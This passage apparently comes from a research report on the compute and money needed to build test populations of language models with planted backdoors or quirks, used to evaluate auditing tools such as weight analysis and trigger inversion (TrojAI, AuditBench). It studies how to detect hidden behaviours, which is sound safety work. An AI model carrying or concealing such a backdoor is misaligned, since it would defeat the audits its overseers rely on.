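Tools vary enormously in how much computing they need. A weight-reading classifier needs one pass over a model's weights, while an investigator may hold a long conversation with the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between computing and effectiveness in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans, or hidden backdoors, in trained models. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, but became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, which searches for the input that activates a backdoor, needed far more computing and was arguably the most successful method in the programme's detection competition. A builder who plans only for the computing that weight analysis needs may therefore have too little to run the kind of tool that works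 on larger models.

Even with models of about a billion parameters, Szablewski and colleagues had only enough compute to try steering and the two lenses on a selection of their 96 distilled students.

The easiest way to save is to run fewer repeats. In the earlier example of a tool that succeeds half the time on 56 models, cutting the runs per model from 16 to 4 raises the standard error only from 6.1 to 6.6 percentage points. It would also cut the largest item in the *AuditBench* estimate by three quarters. Scoring a tool's raw outputs costs even less, but in *AuditBench* those scores often predicted poorly whether the tool helped the investigator.

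### Leftover models

Builders usually have to train more models than they can use. TrojAI released 19,264 models, 41 percent of those it trained, and had 28,235 left over. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some leftovers were extras, while others did not meet the release criteria for accuracy or for how reliably the trojan worked. The yield of usable models was therefore above 41 percent, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many leftovers were extras.

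If the yield were 41 percent, a builder would have to train and check about 2.4 models for every one kept. That hardly matters for an adapter that costs a few dollars, but it would add about $2,000 to the cost of each 410-million-parameter model. Stopping bad runs early would save little, because in PolyPythias a builder would have spent 84 percent of the money before a run's final performance became predictable.

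Strict standards often lead to low yields. Only about a quarter of Wang and colleagues' clinical models met their standard. Discarding the models that fail also changes the population. If one recipe fails more often on subtle behaviours, the remaining models will make it look better at planting behaviours than it is.

Builders training a meta-model may not need to discard models that fail to show their intended behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues trained three introspection adapters with the rare-quirk models that never showed their behaviour in testing, and three without them. The results were about the same, so they kept these models. A model can learn something about a behaviour without showing it on the test prompts, which may be why the labels did no harm. Failed models are a bigger problem in a test suite, because a tool that finds nothing in one may be right.

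### Cheaper ways to make models

| Way to save | Approximate saving | Variation it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A 14M model instead of a 410M one | 29 times cheaper to train | Abilities and failures that appear only in larger models |
| 8.2 billion training tokens instead of 300 billion | 37 times cheaper to train | Changes late in training |
| Adapters on a frozen model | 440 times cheaper in the example above | Pretraining, and changes of higher rank |
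| Distilling an existing planted model | No need to design new training examples | Ways of expressing the behaviour that the teacher lacks |
| Ten branches from one checkpoint at step 100,000 | 63 percent of ten full runs | Starting weights and early data order |
| A public suite | Everything except the tool runs | Any factor that its builder held fixed |

Small models may not show the variation a builder wants to measure. Both unstable PolyPythias runs were at 410 million parameters, so a builder who used the compute for one large run to train 29 seeds of the smallest model might have concluded that training is always stable. Shorter training has a similar drawback. Under a standard scaling rule, the most efficient amount of data for the 410-million-parameter model is about 8.2 billion tokens, but van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving after that point.

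Branching means training one model up to a certain step, copying it, and continuing each copy with different data or settings. The ten branches in the table share the first 70 percent of a run and train separately for the remaining 30 percent, so together they use as much compute as 3.7 full runs instead of 10. But the probes that van der Wal and colleagues trained reached most of their final accuracy by step 10,000 of the model's training. A builder who wants to vary that early period has to branch before it, and even branching at step 10,000 saves only about 6 percent of the compute. Branching is therefore more useful for studying late training or fine-tuning than for reducing the compute needed to study how representations form.

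Distillation replaces an expensive data writer with a model that already has the behaviour. Each student still needs training, checking and matching, and one of the 96 students was incoherent. Students can also be much harder to interpret with tools than ordinary planted models. Mixing the two kinds to enlarge a population would therefore add a confound unless every behaviour came in both kinds.

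Using a public suite is the cheapest option for a single research group, but it doesn't increase the field's sample size. If ten groups test their tools on the same 56 models, their results are easy to compare, but the combined sample is still 56 models. Researchers may also tune their tools to those models over time. A group could instead spend a little on extending a suite, for example by adding the clean controls that *AuditBench* lacks.

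### A new behaviour or another seed?

The earlier variance formula shows how to divide a budget between behaviours and models. Suppose a new behaviour costs c_b, each model costs c_m including its tool runs, and r is the correlation between models with the same behaviour. For a fixed budget, the average score is most precise when the number of models per behaviour is

m = √((c_b/c_m) × (1 − r)/r)

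Extra seeds are worth buying when behaviours are expensive and models with the same behaviour differ a lot. Based on the *AuditBench* estimates, each model costs about $45 and the data for each behaviour about $130. If a person's time brings the cost of a behaviour to $500, and r is 0.5, the formula gives 3.3 models per behaviour. The table shows what $10,000 buys at these prices.

| Models per behaviour | Behaviours | Total models | Effective number |
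|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 14 | 56 | 22 |
| 8 | 11 | 88 | 20 |
| 20 | 7 | 140 | 13 |

The last row has the most models and the least evidence about behaviours in general. If a language model can design a behaviour without help, leaving only the $130 for data, the best number falls to about two. At r = 0.1 and $500 per behaviour, it rises to ten. A builder could estimate r from a pilot with a few behaviours and two or three models of each before spending the rest of the money. The calculation treats models with the same behaviour as interchangeable, so it undervalues extra models that also vary the recipe.

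The case for a second base model is stronger. Suppose differences between bases account for 20 percent of the variance s² in a tool's scores. With K bases, the variance of the average score is at least 0.2s²/K, so the effective number of models can't exceed 5K. With one base the limit is 5, however many behaviours and seeds the builder adds, and a second base raises it to 10.

Researchers can also reuse the existing data to train models on a second base. By the same estimates, training the Qwen 3 14B versions of the *AuditBench* models took about 27 GPU-hours, or $75. Running white-box tools on the new models costs more, because researchers have to train sparse autoencoders and activation oracles for each base. Sheshadri and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, and other builders can also avoid this cost by choosing a base that already has such tools. If they all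 do so, new populations will keep coming from the same few model families.
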